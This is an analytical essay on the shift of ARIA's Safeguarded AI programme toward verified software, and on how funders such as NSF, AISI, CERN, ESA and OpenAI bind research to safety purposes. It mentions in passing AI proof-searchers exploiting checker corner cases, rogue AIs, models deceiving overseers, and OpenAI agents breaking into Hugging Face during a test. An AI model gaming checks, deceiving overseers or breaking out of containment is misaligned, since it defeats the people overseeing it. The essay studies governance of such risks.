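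Tests also miss honest mistakes. If a program gives wrong answers on a share *e* of all inputs, and the tests try *n* inputs at random, the chance that it passes is:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 99% chance of passing 100 tests and a 90% chance of passing 1,000. The program cannot be validly proved correct on every input, so a model rewarded only for proofs would have to fix the fault.

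A small program called a kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules, so people can use an AI system's proofs without trusting the system. Finding a proof takes much longer than checking it. The proof for seL4, the core of a very secure operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI models are getting good at finding proofs. In its 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA cites a test of 12,504 specifications in which ordinary language models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

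A proof checker therefore gives an AI company automatic, low-cost rewards that are hard to cheat. Dalrymple said that frontier companies were "eager for new, challenging tasks" to train their next models, and that ARIA would publish its toolkit so that they could use it to "advance formal reasoning capabilities". Dalrymple called this a "win-win" because models that were better at proofs would make ARIA's tools more useful.

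Even a proof checker can reward a program that doesn't do what its users need. If the specification for a program that sorts a list of names requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The checker may also have bugs, and ARIA expects that AI systems searching for proofs "will relentlessly find any corner cases". ARIA has therefore invited researchers to verify the checkers themselves.

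If training on proofs works, it improves safety and also advances capability. A model that can prove its code correct is safer to rely on and a better programmer. It may be better at finding faults too, since trying to prove a program correct can reveal where it goes wrong. Anthropic found bugs that had gone unnoticed in the libraries for years, and while the libraries' developers can fix such bugs, an attacker could exploit them.

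ARIA has probably contributed little to this spillover, because AI companies had the basic method, training models to write formal proofs through reinforcement learning, before ARIA offered them anything. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing formal proofs, as Ammann notes in a letter inviting applications, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026). ARIA's latest thesis also lists two papers on this method.

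Dalrymple argues that ARIA could drop the machine-learning award because companies would develop the abilities anyway, but also that its toolkit could be "invaluable" to those companies. These arguments are hard to reconcile, though both can be true if the toolkit makes the abilities arrive earlier. In that case, ARIA's safety work would also advance capability, as work on human feedback did.

### The turn to cybersecurity

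Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned competition for AI systems that would control physical equipment. ARIA says on its programme page that events had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems that somebody puts behind it, so an agreement among the leading companies does much less good if anyone can download a dangerous model.

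The new thesis followed in May, after Ammann took over as director. ARIA now thought a timely international consensus on gatekeepers was less likely, and turned to "societal resilience" instead. Roughly, this means making the systems that society depends on harder to break, whoever or whatever attacks them.

ARIA's plans for the tools became more ambitious. It wants large groups of AI agents to produce verified software together, using a database that can reject any new entry without a valid proof. As AI takes over the proofs, mistakes are most likely to be in the specifications, so another part of the work aims to help a few people audit specifications and follow what the agents are doing. ARIA also kept social science research on who should decide which risks are acceptable as part of the programme.

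ARIA chose cybersecurity as its first application. Attackers normally have the advantage because they need only one hole, while defenders have to close them all. AI now finds holes quickly, and each repair closes just one. ARIA argues that proof could reverse this advantage. If a program is proven never to do anything outside a correct specification, attackers have no bug to exploit.

DARPA's HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017, is a good precedent. It built verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, that expert attackers couldn't break. Proof wouldn't stop every kind of attack, since criminals can also trick an employee into giving away a password. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that proof could prevent, and that a solution would be worth a trillion pounds a year or more. The trillion-pound figure relies on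 a total calculated by doubling a rough estimate for 2020, so it deserves little weight.

ARIA offered £20 million in May and has since awarded £22 million to eight projects. The projects include work on containing AI agents and on protecting the code in millions of Android devices. The funding call set out an eight-week cycle in which teams build and verify something for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for one, and the teams spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target.

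In both its 2024 and 2026 theses, ARIA sought applications that could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. It also emphasised adoption in both years. In 2024 it wanted an organisation to run a gatekept system in practice, and it now refuses cybersecurity projects with no plausible route to real use. But the economic benefits and adoption were originally meant to help persuade the world to restrict its most powerful AI, and that is no longer their purpose.

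### A new heading for the programme

ARIA groups its programmes into broad areas it calls opportunity spaces. In early June 2026, Safeguarded AI was still in the Mathematics for Safe AI space. By 24 September, it had moved to Trust Everything, Everywhere, where ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists it.

The old space rested on a published list of beliefs. The first was that future AI could transform or threaten civilisation on a global scale, and another was that ordinary testing wouldn't be reliable enough to certify it. The new space starts from the idea that "trust is becoming the bottleneck to collective flourishing", according to ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, which gives no reason for the move.

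ARIA's work alongside Safeguarded AI now has quite different aims. *Scaling Trust* describes a programme of nearly £50 million to let AI agents negotiate and work together securely on people's behalf. *Opportunity seeds* describes eleven smaller projects on verifying physical things. One studies whether a living organism can keep a signature in its genome as it reproduces and mutates.

The heading may have changed simply because two directors had related interests in verification and one heading covers both. The change is also poor evidence of what researchers do. But ARIA's Act contains no safety purpose, so any such purpose has to be set out in the programme's own documents. The new space's statement of purpose mentions trust between people and machines but not the danger of catastrophe.

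### The case for adaptation

ARIA gave reasons that concern the danger itself. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, powerful models had become openly available, and attacks on software were getting easier. Outsiders can check all three claims. In 2024, Dalrymple had also published the conditions an international agreement would need, so readers can see why ARIA lost confidence in such an agreement.

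Cancelling the award was a good decision by the standard of differential progress. The non-profit would have used public money to make frontier models better at several difficult tasks, and ARIA considered the work open to misuse. ARIA was right to stop if companies were going to pay for those abilities anyway.

Resilience was also part of the 2024 thesis, which aimed to make society less vulnerable to "rogue AIs", meaning systems that act against people's interests on their own. Secure software helps against such systems as well as against criminals. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a provably secure barrier around an AI agent is a practical safety measure. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, it also makes sense to choose work that can produce results before then.

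### The case for drift

The success criteria are the best evidence on the other side. One of the example projects in the 2026 call is a verified version of SSH, the software that administrators use to log in to distant computers. The project could fully succeed without making any AI system more likely to do what its users intend. It would not have qualified for the original applications competition, because every project there was supposed to lead to an AI system behind a gatekeeper. A verified SSH would still protect people, but it is computer security rather than alignment research.

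ARIA now depends more on other people's alignment research. It says that how much AI agents can help it will depend on how well aligned they are, and it plans to monitor the open question of whether frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". ARIA hasn't abandoned the original problem, since its theory projects still cover AI controllers, but it has stopped paying anyone to train a controller that provably meets a specification. Dalrymple expected companies to supply "many" of the missing abilities, but not all. Companies have much less reason to build models that are easy to prove things about than models that are good at proofs.

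The open toolkit is also harder to defend given ARIA's original plan for secrecy. In 2024 ARIA thought the machine-learning work so sensitive that it wanted a review before anything was released. A year later it invited frontier companies to use its tools to improve their models' reasoning, and the published interview contains no discussion of misuse. A proof checker is far less dangerous than a model that can follow any specification, but ARIA still treated a capability gain at the leading companies as a benefit in itself.

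Dalrymple gave faster feedback as a reason for choosing information technology. That is sensible if time is short, but a director on a short contract would want faster feedback anyway. The new direction also suited ARIA's new leadership. Kathleen Fisher, who was about to succeed Gur as chief executive, had led HACMS. There is no sign that Fisher steered the decision. An expert in verified software may well be right about its value, but people also tend to favour methods that have worked for them.

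ARIA dropped machine learning because companies were going to do it, and the same argument now counts against its new work. Since that decision, Anthropic has verified parts of 123 libraries. If companies start to verify widely used software at their own expense, ARIA's £22 million will add less. The money would add most where no company has a strong reason to act, such as in checking the proof checkers or securing old equipment in water and power plants. ARIA's call lists both kinds of target, so it can still choose such projects.

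The cancelled award is the strongest evidence of adaptation. The change of goal in 2026, when ARIA replaced a plan for controlling powerful AI with one for surviving it, is weaker evidence. The new goal may be the right response to a world that won't agree on controls, but it leaves alignment as a smaller part of the programme.

The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA hasn't decided whether to hold another competition for applications before then. More cybersecurity work would be the easy choice because customers are already waiting for it. Returning to AI controllers for power grids or medical devices would be slower and harder to sell, but it would test whether anyone can make the original gatekeeper work.

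## Limits written into funding calls and charters

Four people at ARIA could redirect £18 million because ARIA had never bound itself to Safeguarded AI's original purpose. A funder can bind itself in advance by using a scope clause in a call for proposals or a charter to rule out certain kinds of research, or by writing a purpose into the founding documents of the organisation that will do the work. Either limit works only if someone can tell when the organisation has broken it and can act on it.

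### The NSF clause

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) offered $20 million over two years for research on "learning-enabled" systems, such as self-driving cars, which have a part that learns from data. Its partners were the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (NSF, 2023) sets out the programme's rules.

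NSF wouldn't consider proposals that increased safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety". It gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example of such a metric. Suppose a team wants to train a medical model on ten times as much data. The model would make fewer dangerous recommendations, but only because it would make fewer mistakes of every kind, so the proposal is ineligible. Another team wants the same model to detect when a patient is unlike anyone in its training data and alert a doctor. That proposal is eligible even if the model's average accuracy stays the same.

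NSF also excluded proposals that applied existing methods without addressing safety, and all research on securing systems against attackers. It would have rejected ARIA's example of a verified version of SSH because it is security research and has no part that learns.

Some people who welcomed the call online took it to exclude all research with a large capability spillover. The clause is narrower than that. It concerns how a project makes a system safer, and it puts no limit on how much more capable the project makes the system. Three invented proposals show the difference. Assume that each extra point of general performance normally brings half a point of safety, and that "primarily" means more than half:

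| Proposal | Total safety gain | Gain in general performance | Safety gain due to performance | Share of safety gain due to performance | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| Q | 6 | 10 | 5 | 83% | No |
| R | 20 | 16 | 8 | 40% | Yes |

R advances capability more than Q does, but it is eligible because most of its safety gain doesn't come from that advance. Funding R may well be right, since it offers 12 points of safety that ordinary progress wouldn't bring, while Q offers 1. But someone would still have to weigh those 12 points against R's 16 points of capability, and the clause gave reviewers no reason to do so.

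Much of the research that advanced both safety and capability would probably have been eligible under NSF's call. Learning from human feedback makes a model follow people's intentions directly, rather than through better scores on standard tests. The induction-heads research fits even more easily, because NSF invited work on interpreting "the internal logic of learned models". In the same sentence, NSF also invited methods for improving performance by adapting that logic, which is close to what Goodfire now sells.

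Reviewers of a proposal have only the applicants' predictions, not figures like those in the table, and applicants can describe the same experiments in different ways. An applicant could fairly have proposed *Let's Verify Step by Step* as "We will raise accuracy in mathematics by checking each step," which sounds ineligible, or as "We will train models to reason in steps that people have approved," which sounds like safety research.

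### A wider clause

A funder could ask applicants whether their safety research would also advance AI capability. The questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika attached to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* includes a similar question. As reproduced in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, the question is whether the work helps research towards any of a long list of general goals, including reasoning, planning, helpfulness and "executing clear instructions". For work on human feedback, the answer would be yes for at least two of these goals.

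Hendrycks and Mazeika meant the questionnaire to help researchers think about their own papers. Rejecting every proposal that answered yes would be far too strict, because it would leave a funder with little alignment research to fund. The funder could instead require applicants who answer yes to estimate the spillover and explain why the safety gain is worth it, though their interest in winning the grant could bias their answers.

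Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn against requiring every safety project to reduce a risk directly. Accidents in complex systems usually have several causes, including tired operators, pressure to hurry and a poor safety culture. A project that makes safety features cheaper may prevent accidents without fixing any particular fault. A clause strict enough to exclude all disguised capability research would also exclude some of these projects.

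### How NSF applied its clause

NSF staff pick the reviewers for each proposal, usually three to ten outside experts, and then make the decision themselves. For this call, reviewers used NSF's two standard criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, and four extra ones about the system, the safety rationale, the safety plan and how the team would test it. None was about capability, and NSF's list of broader impacts includes "increased economic competitiveness of the United States", so a capability gain could have improved an eligible proposal's score.

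NSF keeps reviews confidential and sends applicants only their own, so outsiders can't see how often reviewers used the clause or what they took "primarily" to mean. But the winners are public. In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. A Princeton team planned to build a supervisor that watches a robot and steps in before it does something unsafe. Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned to test how learning systems on the power grid cope with rare events. Only two projects, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois, were mainly about generative AI.

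None of these looks like capability research presented as safety research. A few, such as the University of Virginia's plan to find and fix rare failures in self-driving software, would improve products. But a better emergency supervisor for robots does very little to improve the most capable language models.

The exclusion probably deserves only part of the credit. NSF also required every applicant to define safety precisely, list the conditions under which the system would be safe, and test the claim. It returned without review any proposal that lacked the required sections. A team that only wanted a more accurate model would have struggled to write those sections, but so would a team studying whether a future model might deceive its overseers, because nobody can yet define such deception precisely. The requirements suited engineers who already work with exact safety limits, and most of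 the researchers NSF chose came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled machines, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025).

That workshop, held in February 2025, brought the grant holders together with other AI researchers. The organisers wanted a broader view of safety and identified two more research areas as critical to it. One was improving the factuality and logical reasoning of foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. Two years earlier, a proposal to improve a model's reasoning would have risked exclusion as work on standard performance. If a funder starts to treat reasoning as a safety property, better scores on reasoning tests are no longer "unrelated to safety", and the clause stops excluding them even though its wording hasn't changed.

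The workshop's view may still be right, since a chatbot that invents facts is dangerous in a clinic. The report was also a research agenda, not a funding decision. But it shows how a research community can shift the meaning of a clause while sincerely supporting its purpose.

NSF did face outside scrutiny from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which could observe the review process, read the panels' summaries and unattributed reviews, and see the winners' reports. They couldn't overrule NSF, but they could decline to pay for another round if the programme lost its focus. A minister or parliamentary committee would rarely have such detailed information about individual grants.

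The clause applied only to this call, which NSF has since archived. NSF remained free to fund other AI research on other terms. By 2026 a senior NSF official was promoting AI Forge partly as a way to advance AI capabilities.

### The Alignment Project's terms

AISI took a more open approach when it launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. *Our priority research areas* defines the fund's scope by two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. AISI encouraged applicants who weren't sure whether their idea fitted to apply anyway.

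*The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists the five criteria AISI used to judge proposals in the first stage: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's apparent ability to deliver. None of them concerned AI capability. To show that their work was actionable, applicants had to plan for its use and consider how it matched the needs of industry or regulators. This is a sensible requirement for a safety project, but without a question about spillover it gives an advantage to work that companies already want. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria, so even a strict rule from AISI might not have bound its partners.

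The UK AI Security Institute lists the funders as government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropic and venture capital organisations, and four large technology companies. One of the companies, OpenAI, provided £5.6 million of the £27 million, or 21%.

*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI's answers to applicants, states that universities and non-profits would normally get grants, while companies might get venture capital in exchange for shares. An investor with shares gains if a safety method sells well, whatever the reason people buy it. Whether researchers could publish or sell their results would "likely be determined on a case-by-case basis", and companies with venture capital might face extra considerations about sensitive or commercial information.

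Researchers own what they invent but must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence, which it can pass on to others. This could help safety, because a start-up couldn't keep exclusive control of a good method for monitoring AI agents. It could also spread a capability gain, since the answers don't rule out passing the licence to an AI company.

Flexible terms have advantages. A team that discovers a dangerous way to bypass a model's safeguards shouldn't have to publish it, and the same rule may not suit both a theorist and a start-up. The open scope also attracted people new to the subject. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. A long list of exclusions might have put off economists and mathematicians who didn't yet know what counts as a capability gain.

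One of the three projects that AISI chose to showcase could clearly advance capability as well as safety. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's numbers during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible models an ordinary optimiser will produce. Their method should make the outcome follow a known probability distribution, which might let engineers steer training away from a misaligned model. They will also test whether a change to the model's attention blocks "can speed up convergence and improve performance", meaning faster training and a better model.

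This project might well have passed NSF's clause too, because its safety case depends on predictable training rather than better performance. But the clause would at least have given the researchers a reason to separate the two effects. AISI could have asked for that separation during the weeks when its staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. It already kept those staff off the final panel so that they wouldn't judge projects they had come to support.

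In February 2026, AISI promised to open a second round that summer, which would have shown whether it wanted to change these terms. AISI now says on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason there for the change.

### ARIA's conditions for a new organisation

ARIA was more ambitious with its £18 million award for machine learning. It tried to control who would own the resulting tools and in whose interest the owners would make decisions. It didn't restrict the research topic, because the purpose was to build powerful tools. Because of the risk of misuse, ARIA wrote in its April 2025 call that the organisation it funded would have to "push the frontier" in governance and security as well as in research.

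According to the final call in June, ARIA would fund only a British non-profit with world-class cybersecurity. The non-profit's board would have a single mission: to ensure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing its AI served "humanity and society at large". Companies couldn't apply directly, and universities couldn't host the work themselves, because ARIA didn't expect either to have strong enough governance and security.

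On other points, ARIA asked applicants to explain how they would make features such as non-profit status "as far as possible, immutable", how they would choose and replace board members, and how they would keep intellectual property from leaving the organisation and its mission through a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence. ARIA admitted that it didn't know the best structure. Applicants could use up to 40 pages for these organisational questions and up to 10 for the technical ones.

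British law already offers some of this protection. One legal form that ARIA suggested, the community interest company, has an "asset lock" that stops the company from giving its assets away to private owners, but the company may still sell them at full market price. Suppose the non-profit owned a method for training provably safe controllers, and an AI company offered £50 million for exclusive rights. If that was a fair price, the asset lock would keep the money in the non-profit but would not prevent the deal. ARIA was therefore right to ask about exclusive licences, and applicants would have needed an extra rule in the company's constitution to address the problem.

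A charity has a different safeguard, because it normally needs the Charity Commission's consent to change its purposes. That would stop the board from abandoning safety altogether, but it wouldn't help much if the board kept the same purposes and came to believe that licensing the charity's methods to every AI company was the best way to serve humanity.

ARIA also allowed a leading AI developer to take part through an affiliated non-profit, which could share the developer's branding, staff and funding as long as the two had separate boards and legal structures. ARIA told companies that this could expand "the market for their AI capabilities" into critical infrastructure. The non-profit could keep its intellectual property and still pass a capability to its parent by granting it a non-exclusive licence to a method.

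Applicants had to find outside funding worth at least 20% of ARIA's grant, or £3.6 million. At that minimum, outside funders would have supplied one sixth of a £21.6 million budget. ARIA wanted this partly to help the organisation become independent of ARIA. The grant was due to end with 2027, after which the organisation would have had to rely entirely on other funders. For two years, ARIA could have threatened to stop payments. From 2028, only the board, the regulator and the new funders would have had any power over the organisation, and the new funders might have cared more about products than about safety.

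ARIA would also have judged applicants on their benefit to the UK and asked how they would keep most of the work in the country. That needn't conflict with serving humanity, but it might if, for example, a British energy company wanted a method that the board thought too risky to release.

ARIA cancelled the award before any organisation had to operate under these conditions, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked. Older organisations have operated under purpose clauses long enough to be more informative.

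### Purpose clauses at CERN, ESA and OpenAI

The treaties that created CERN (the European physics laboratory) and the European Space Agency (ESA) each contain a clause stating the organization's purpose. OpenAI wrote its own purpose clause.

| Organisation | Limit or purpose | Who can enforce it | Who can reinterpret or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | "no concern with work for military requirements" | Member states, if necessary at the International Court of Justice | Its council interprets it, but every member state must accept an amendment |
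| ESA | "for exclusively peaceful purposes" | Member states, if necessary through arbitration | Its council interprets it, but every member state must accept an amendment |
| OpenAI | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) should benefit all of humanity | Mainly the attorneys general of Delaware and California | The board of its non-profit |

CERN's clause against military work has lasted since the 1950s. No dispute about it has reached the International Court of Justice, and CERN hasn't turned into a weapons laboratory. The clause is fairly easy to apply, because people can usually tell whether an army has asked for a piece of work. It has also faced little pressure, because the particles CERN studies have little military use and member states that want weapons research can do it at home.

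The same article of CERN's convention requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available, so anyone can use them, including armed forces. CERN released the software for the World Wide Web to the public in 1993, and armies now use the web. This didn't break the clause, which limits the purposes of CERN's own work and not how others use the results. An alignment agency that published everything could fully comply with a similar clause and still produce large capability spillovers.

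The word "peaceful" in ESA's convention has proved more flexible. Lawyers have argued since the start of the space age about whether it means non-military or only non-aggressive. A satellite that helps an army spot an invasion would be allowed only under the second reading. By the early 2000s ESA had concluded that its convention allowed it to run defence programmes. It also helped develop Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, which has an encrypted service that armed forces can use.

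In November 2025, ministers from ESA's member states went further at a meeting in Bremen, affirming that ESA could develop space systems for security and defence. They also backed a new programme, European Resilience from Space, that would combine satellite images, navigation and communications for civilian and military users. They didn't amend the convention, which still contains the words "exclusively peaceful purposes".

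This can reasonably be called adaptation. Russia had invaded Ukraine, European governments worried about relying on American satellites, and a country can defend itself peacefully if "peacefully" means without attacking anyone. Someone who had always read the clause as a ban on military work would call it drift. In either case, the governments that own ESA made the decision openly, so the change didn't come from within the agency. But only those governments can enforce the clause, so nobody can hold them to the old reading when they all want a new one.

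OpenAI is a closer parallel to an alignment agency, because its commercial success came out of its own research. It began as a non-profit in 2015, and in its 2018 charter it said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised in the charter that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI's own leaders would judge whether a rival met that description, and they have never announced that one did.

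OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board had the legal power to put the mission before profit. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them with valuable shares at stake, and Altman was back within five days. The board had legal authority over the company but couldn't run it without the staff.

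In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. Critics objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who are responsible for protecting charitable assets, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in charge. The restructuring went ahead that October and removed the cap on investors' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a kind of company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. It also kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

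The attorneys general obtained conditions in return for not opposing the deal. For instance, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This is probably the best example of outside enforcement in AI so far. The attorneys general had legal power, could demand information and didn't own shares.

The attorneys general also had a convenient moment to act, because OpenAI needed their consent to a single large transaction. They have no such opportunity with everyday research decisions. If OpenAI moved half its safety researchers to a profitable product, the attorneys general might never hear of it, and they would find it hard to prove that humanity had benefited less. Members of the public have even less power. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to make a public benefit corporation balance its purpose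 against profit, and they must generally own at least 2% of the shares between them.

### Enforcing a limit on a public agency

Parliament could write a safety purpose into a British alignment agency's Act. The agency would have no shareholders or state attorney general watching it, but someone with a sufficient interest in the matter could ask a court to review a decision that seemed to go beyond that purpose. Judges can deal with an agency that ignores its Act, but they are reluctant to second-guess experts on scientific questions, such as whether a reasoning checker mainly makes AI safer or more capable.

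A clause in a funding call is weaker still, because the funder that wrote it also applies it. Rejected applicants would have a motive to complain if capability research won the money, but they rarely see the winning proposals. The agency could give them evidence to check by publishing, with each award, a short statement of how the project met the clause. NSF already publishes summaries of its awards, and AISI publishes a list of winners, so this would take little extra work.

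The wording also affects who can enforce a clause. Suppose an agency is choosing between these three:

1. "The agency shall fund AI research that benefits humanity."
2. "The agency shall not fund research that makes AI safer mainly by making it more capable."
3. "The agency shall not pay to train any model that beats the best public models on the tests listed below."

Almost nobody could prove a breach of the first limit. An expert panel could apply the second, though its members would sometimes disagree. A journalist could check the third, but its list of tests would soon be out of date, and it would have missed the induction-heads research, which trained no record-breaking model. An agency could combine the second and third, enforcing the third strictly and leaving the second to the panel's judgment. The panel would need to review each project again after the results came in, because even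 honest applicants can only guess at the spillover when they propose the work.

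## Review before release and during the programme

Once a project has produced a result, a release review panel decides whether and how to share it outside the organisation. Someone has to settle in advance what starts a review, who sits on the panel and who hears appeals. The panel may allow publication, delay it, restrict the result to named people, withhold the result, or stop the project.

In its April 2025 call, ARIA required its planned machine-learning non-profit to have a "robust process" for deciding when to publish papers, grant commercial licences, offer online access to a model, or release a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The non-profit could immediately cut off online access if somebody misused a model, but it could not recall a published paper or weights that people had already downloaded.

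ARIA also planned for a separate social science team to "red-team" these go/no-go decisions by trying to make the process fail, to find its weak points. For example, the team might have submitted a fictional method with a hidden misuse to see whether the non-profit would approve it. But ARIA would have paid both teams, so the testers would have had some reason not to embarrass the programme. ARIA left the details of the process to applicants and then cancelled the award, so nobody has tried it. Biologists have much more experience with review.

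### Dangerous experiments in biology

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them to leave key details out of their papers, then changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. By the time the board met, the altered viruses already existed and one team had described its work at a conference. American officials have since put more effort into reviewing experiments before they fund them.

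On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a germ more harmful, for instance by helping it spread. New review rules were due to take effect the next day, and universities had prepared for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace those rules. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, immediately stopped accepting applications for such work under its *Implementation Update*.

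The replacement took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research and creates a review for experiments that might turn into it:

1. Before applying for money, researchers state in writing whether their experiment could have any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ resistant to treatment, with serious consequences for society. An outcome counts if experts would expect it with more than a trivial likelihood.
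2. If it could, a committee of at least five experts at the researchers' own institution helps them weigh the risks and benefits and plan safeguards.
3. A single national body reviews the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation. The funding agency then decides.
4. Once the work starts, the institution's committee checks it at least once a year. If the experiment may have crossed into the banned category, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

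Members at both levels must have no conflicts of interest, and the national body must report publicly each year on its recommendations. The policy does not provide for appeals.

The first step depends on researchers noticing a problem in their own work. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts*, a study of European grant proposals, cites evidence that researchers are generally bad at this. The national body may therefore audit a random sample of up to 25% of the "no risk" statements each year.

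An alignment funder could copy this. Suppose it has 60 projects, as AISI's Alignment Project does, and six teams have wrongly stated that their work has no capability spillover. If the funder audits 15 projects at random, it has an 84% chance of picking at least one of the six, though the auditors would still have to recognise the spillover.

The new system has no results yet. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension of possibly dangerous work continues until the agencies have issued guidance and set up the national body. The guidance was due in November and the body in October, but neither step appears to have been announced. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that funders paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, and that the projects were still paused in September. Critics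 pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

Even some scientists who want stricter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will confuse people, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were broad enough to hamper the response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). An alignment agency could avoid some of these problems by appointing its panel before requiring anyone to stop work.

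It also matters whom the reviewers work for, because people who work for a funder have an interest in its projects going ahead. In 2016 a committee of NIH's own scientists considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments in Wuhan. Emails published in U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* indicate that members had doubts but relied on assumptions and let the work go ahead without checking further. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group, and a casual review doesn't prove that the decision was wrong.

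Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent agency that would review risky research before any federal funder paid for it, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The new body under the 2026 policy is partly independent. No single funder controls it, but the funders set it up together and government officials will sit on it.

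Independent reviewers would be even harder to find in AI, because many of the people who best understand how to train large models work for AI companies or own shares in them.

### Grant money that depends on review

At Stanford University, researchers who apply to an AI grant programme must complete an Ethics and Society Review before they receive any money. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year. Applicants write a statement about the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. The programme chooses proposals on merit, then sends them to a panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy. At least two panellists read each proposal. The panel can ask for changes or recommend against funding, but the programme makes the final decision.

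| Type of grant | Proposals reviewed | Panel asked for a response | Panel eventually supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Seed (small, early-stage) | 35 | 10 | 35 |

Some of the changes were specific. For example, after the panel asked whether schools might use AI tutors to replace teachers, a team building such tutors promised to design them for use with a teacher in the room.

The panel was gentler with a project on analysing satellite images. The researchers acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use their models for surveillance, but argued that these governments could already collect the data to build their own. The panel replied that naming a possible misuse "does not carry teeth" and suggested further work, but didn't require an answer. AI researchers often defend capability spillovers by similarly arguing that companies would have made the discovery anyway,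 and a panel that never tests this claim will approve almost everything.

In a survey, 58% of researchers felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again. Researchers from only 23 of the 35 seed projects responded, and the published version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the first figure. A few researchers had applied partly because of the review, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than average. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show whether the projects did less harm.

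Bernstein and colleagues found that early applicants tended to name a risk on the form and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan for dealing with it. An alignment funder could likewise ask applicants what they will do if their method makes training cheaper, as well as whether it might.

CASBS, a Stanford research centre involved in the review, says that researchers can still change their projects at this stage, and that tying review to funding brings in people who would never volunteer for it. But the panel sees only the proposals that the programme already wants to fund, so it can help improve a proposal for an AI tutor but can't challenge the programme's choice of AI tutors over a neglected question.

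### Secrecy by default

RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "information hazards" for findings that are scientifically valuable but could do serious harm if misused. Some AI safety organisations treat findings that advance AI capability as information hazards and have adopted stricter publication policies than a university could.

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it made an explicit decision to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. This reversed the usual practice, in which researchers publish unless someone objects. Two years later MIRI announced that its main line of research had made less progress than it had hoped and that it was changing course. Outsiders hadn't seen most of the work, so they couldn't tell what had gone wrong, suggest a fix, or judge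 whether the secrecy had prevented any capability gain.

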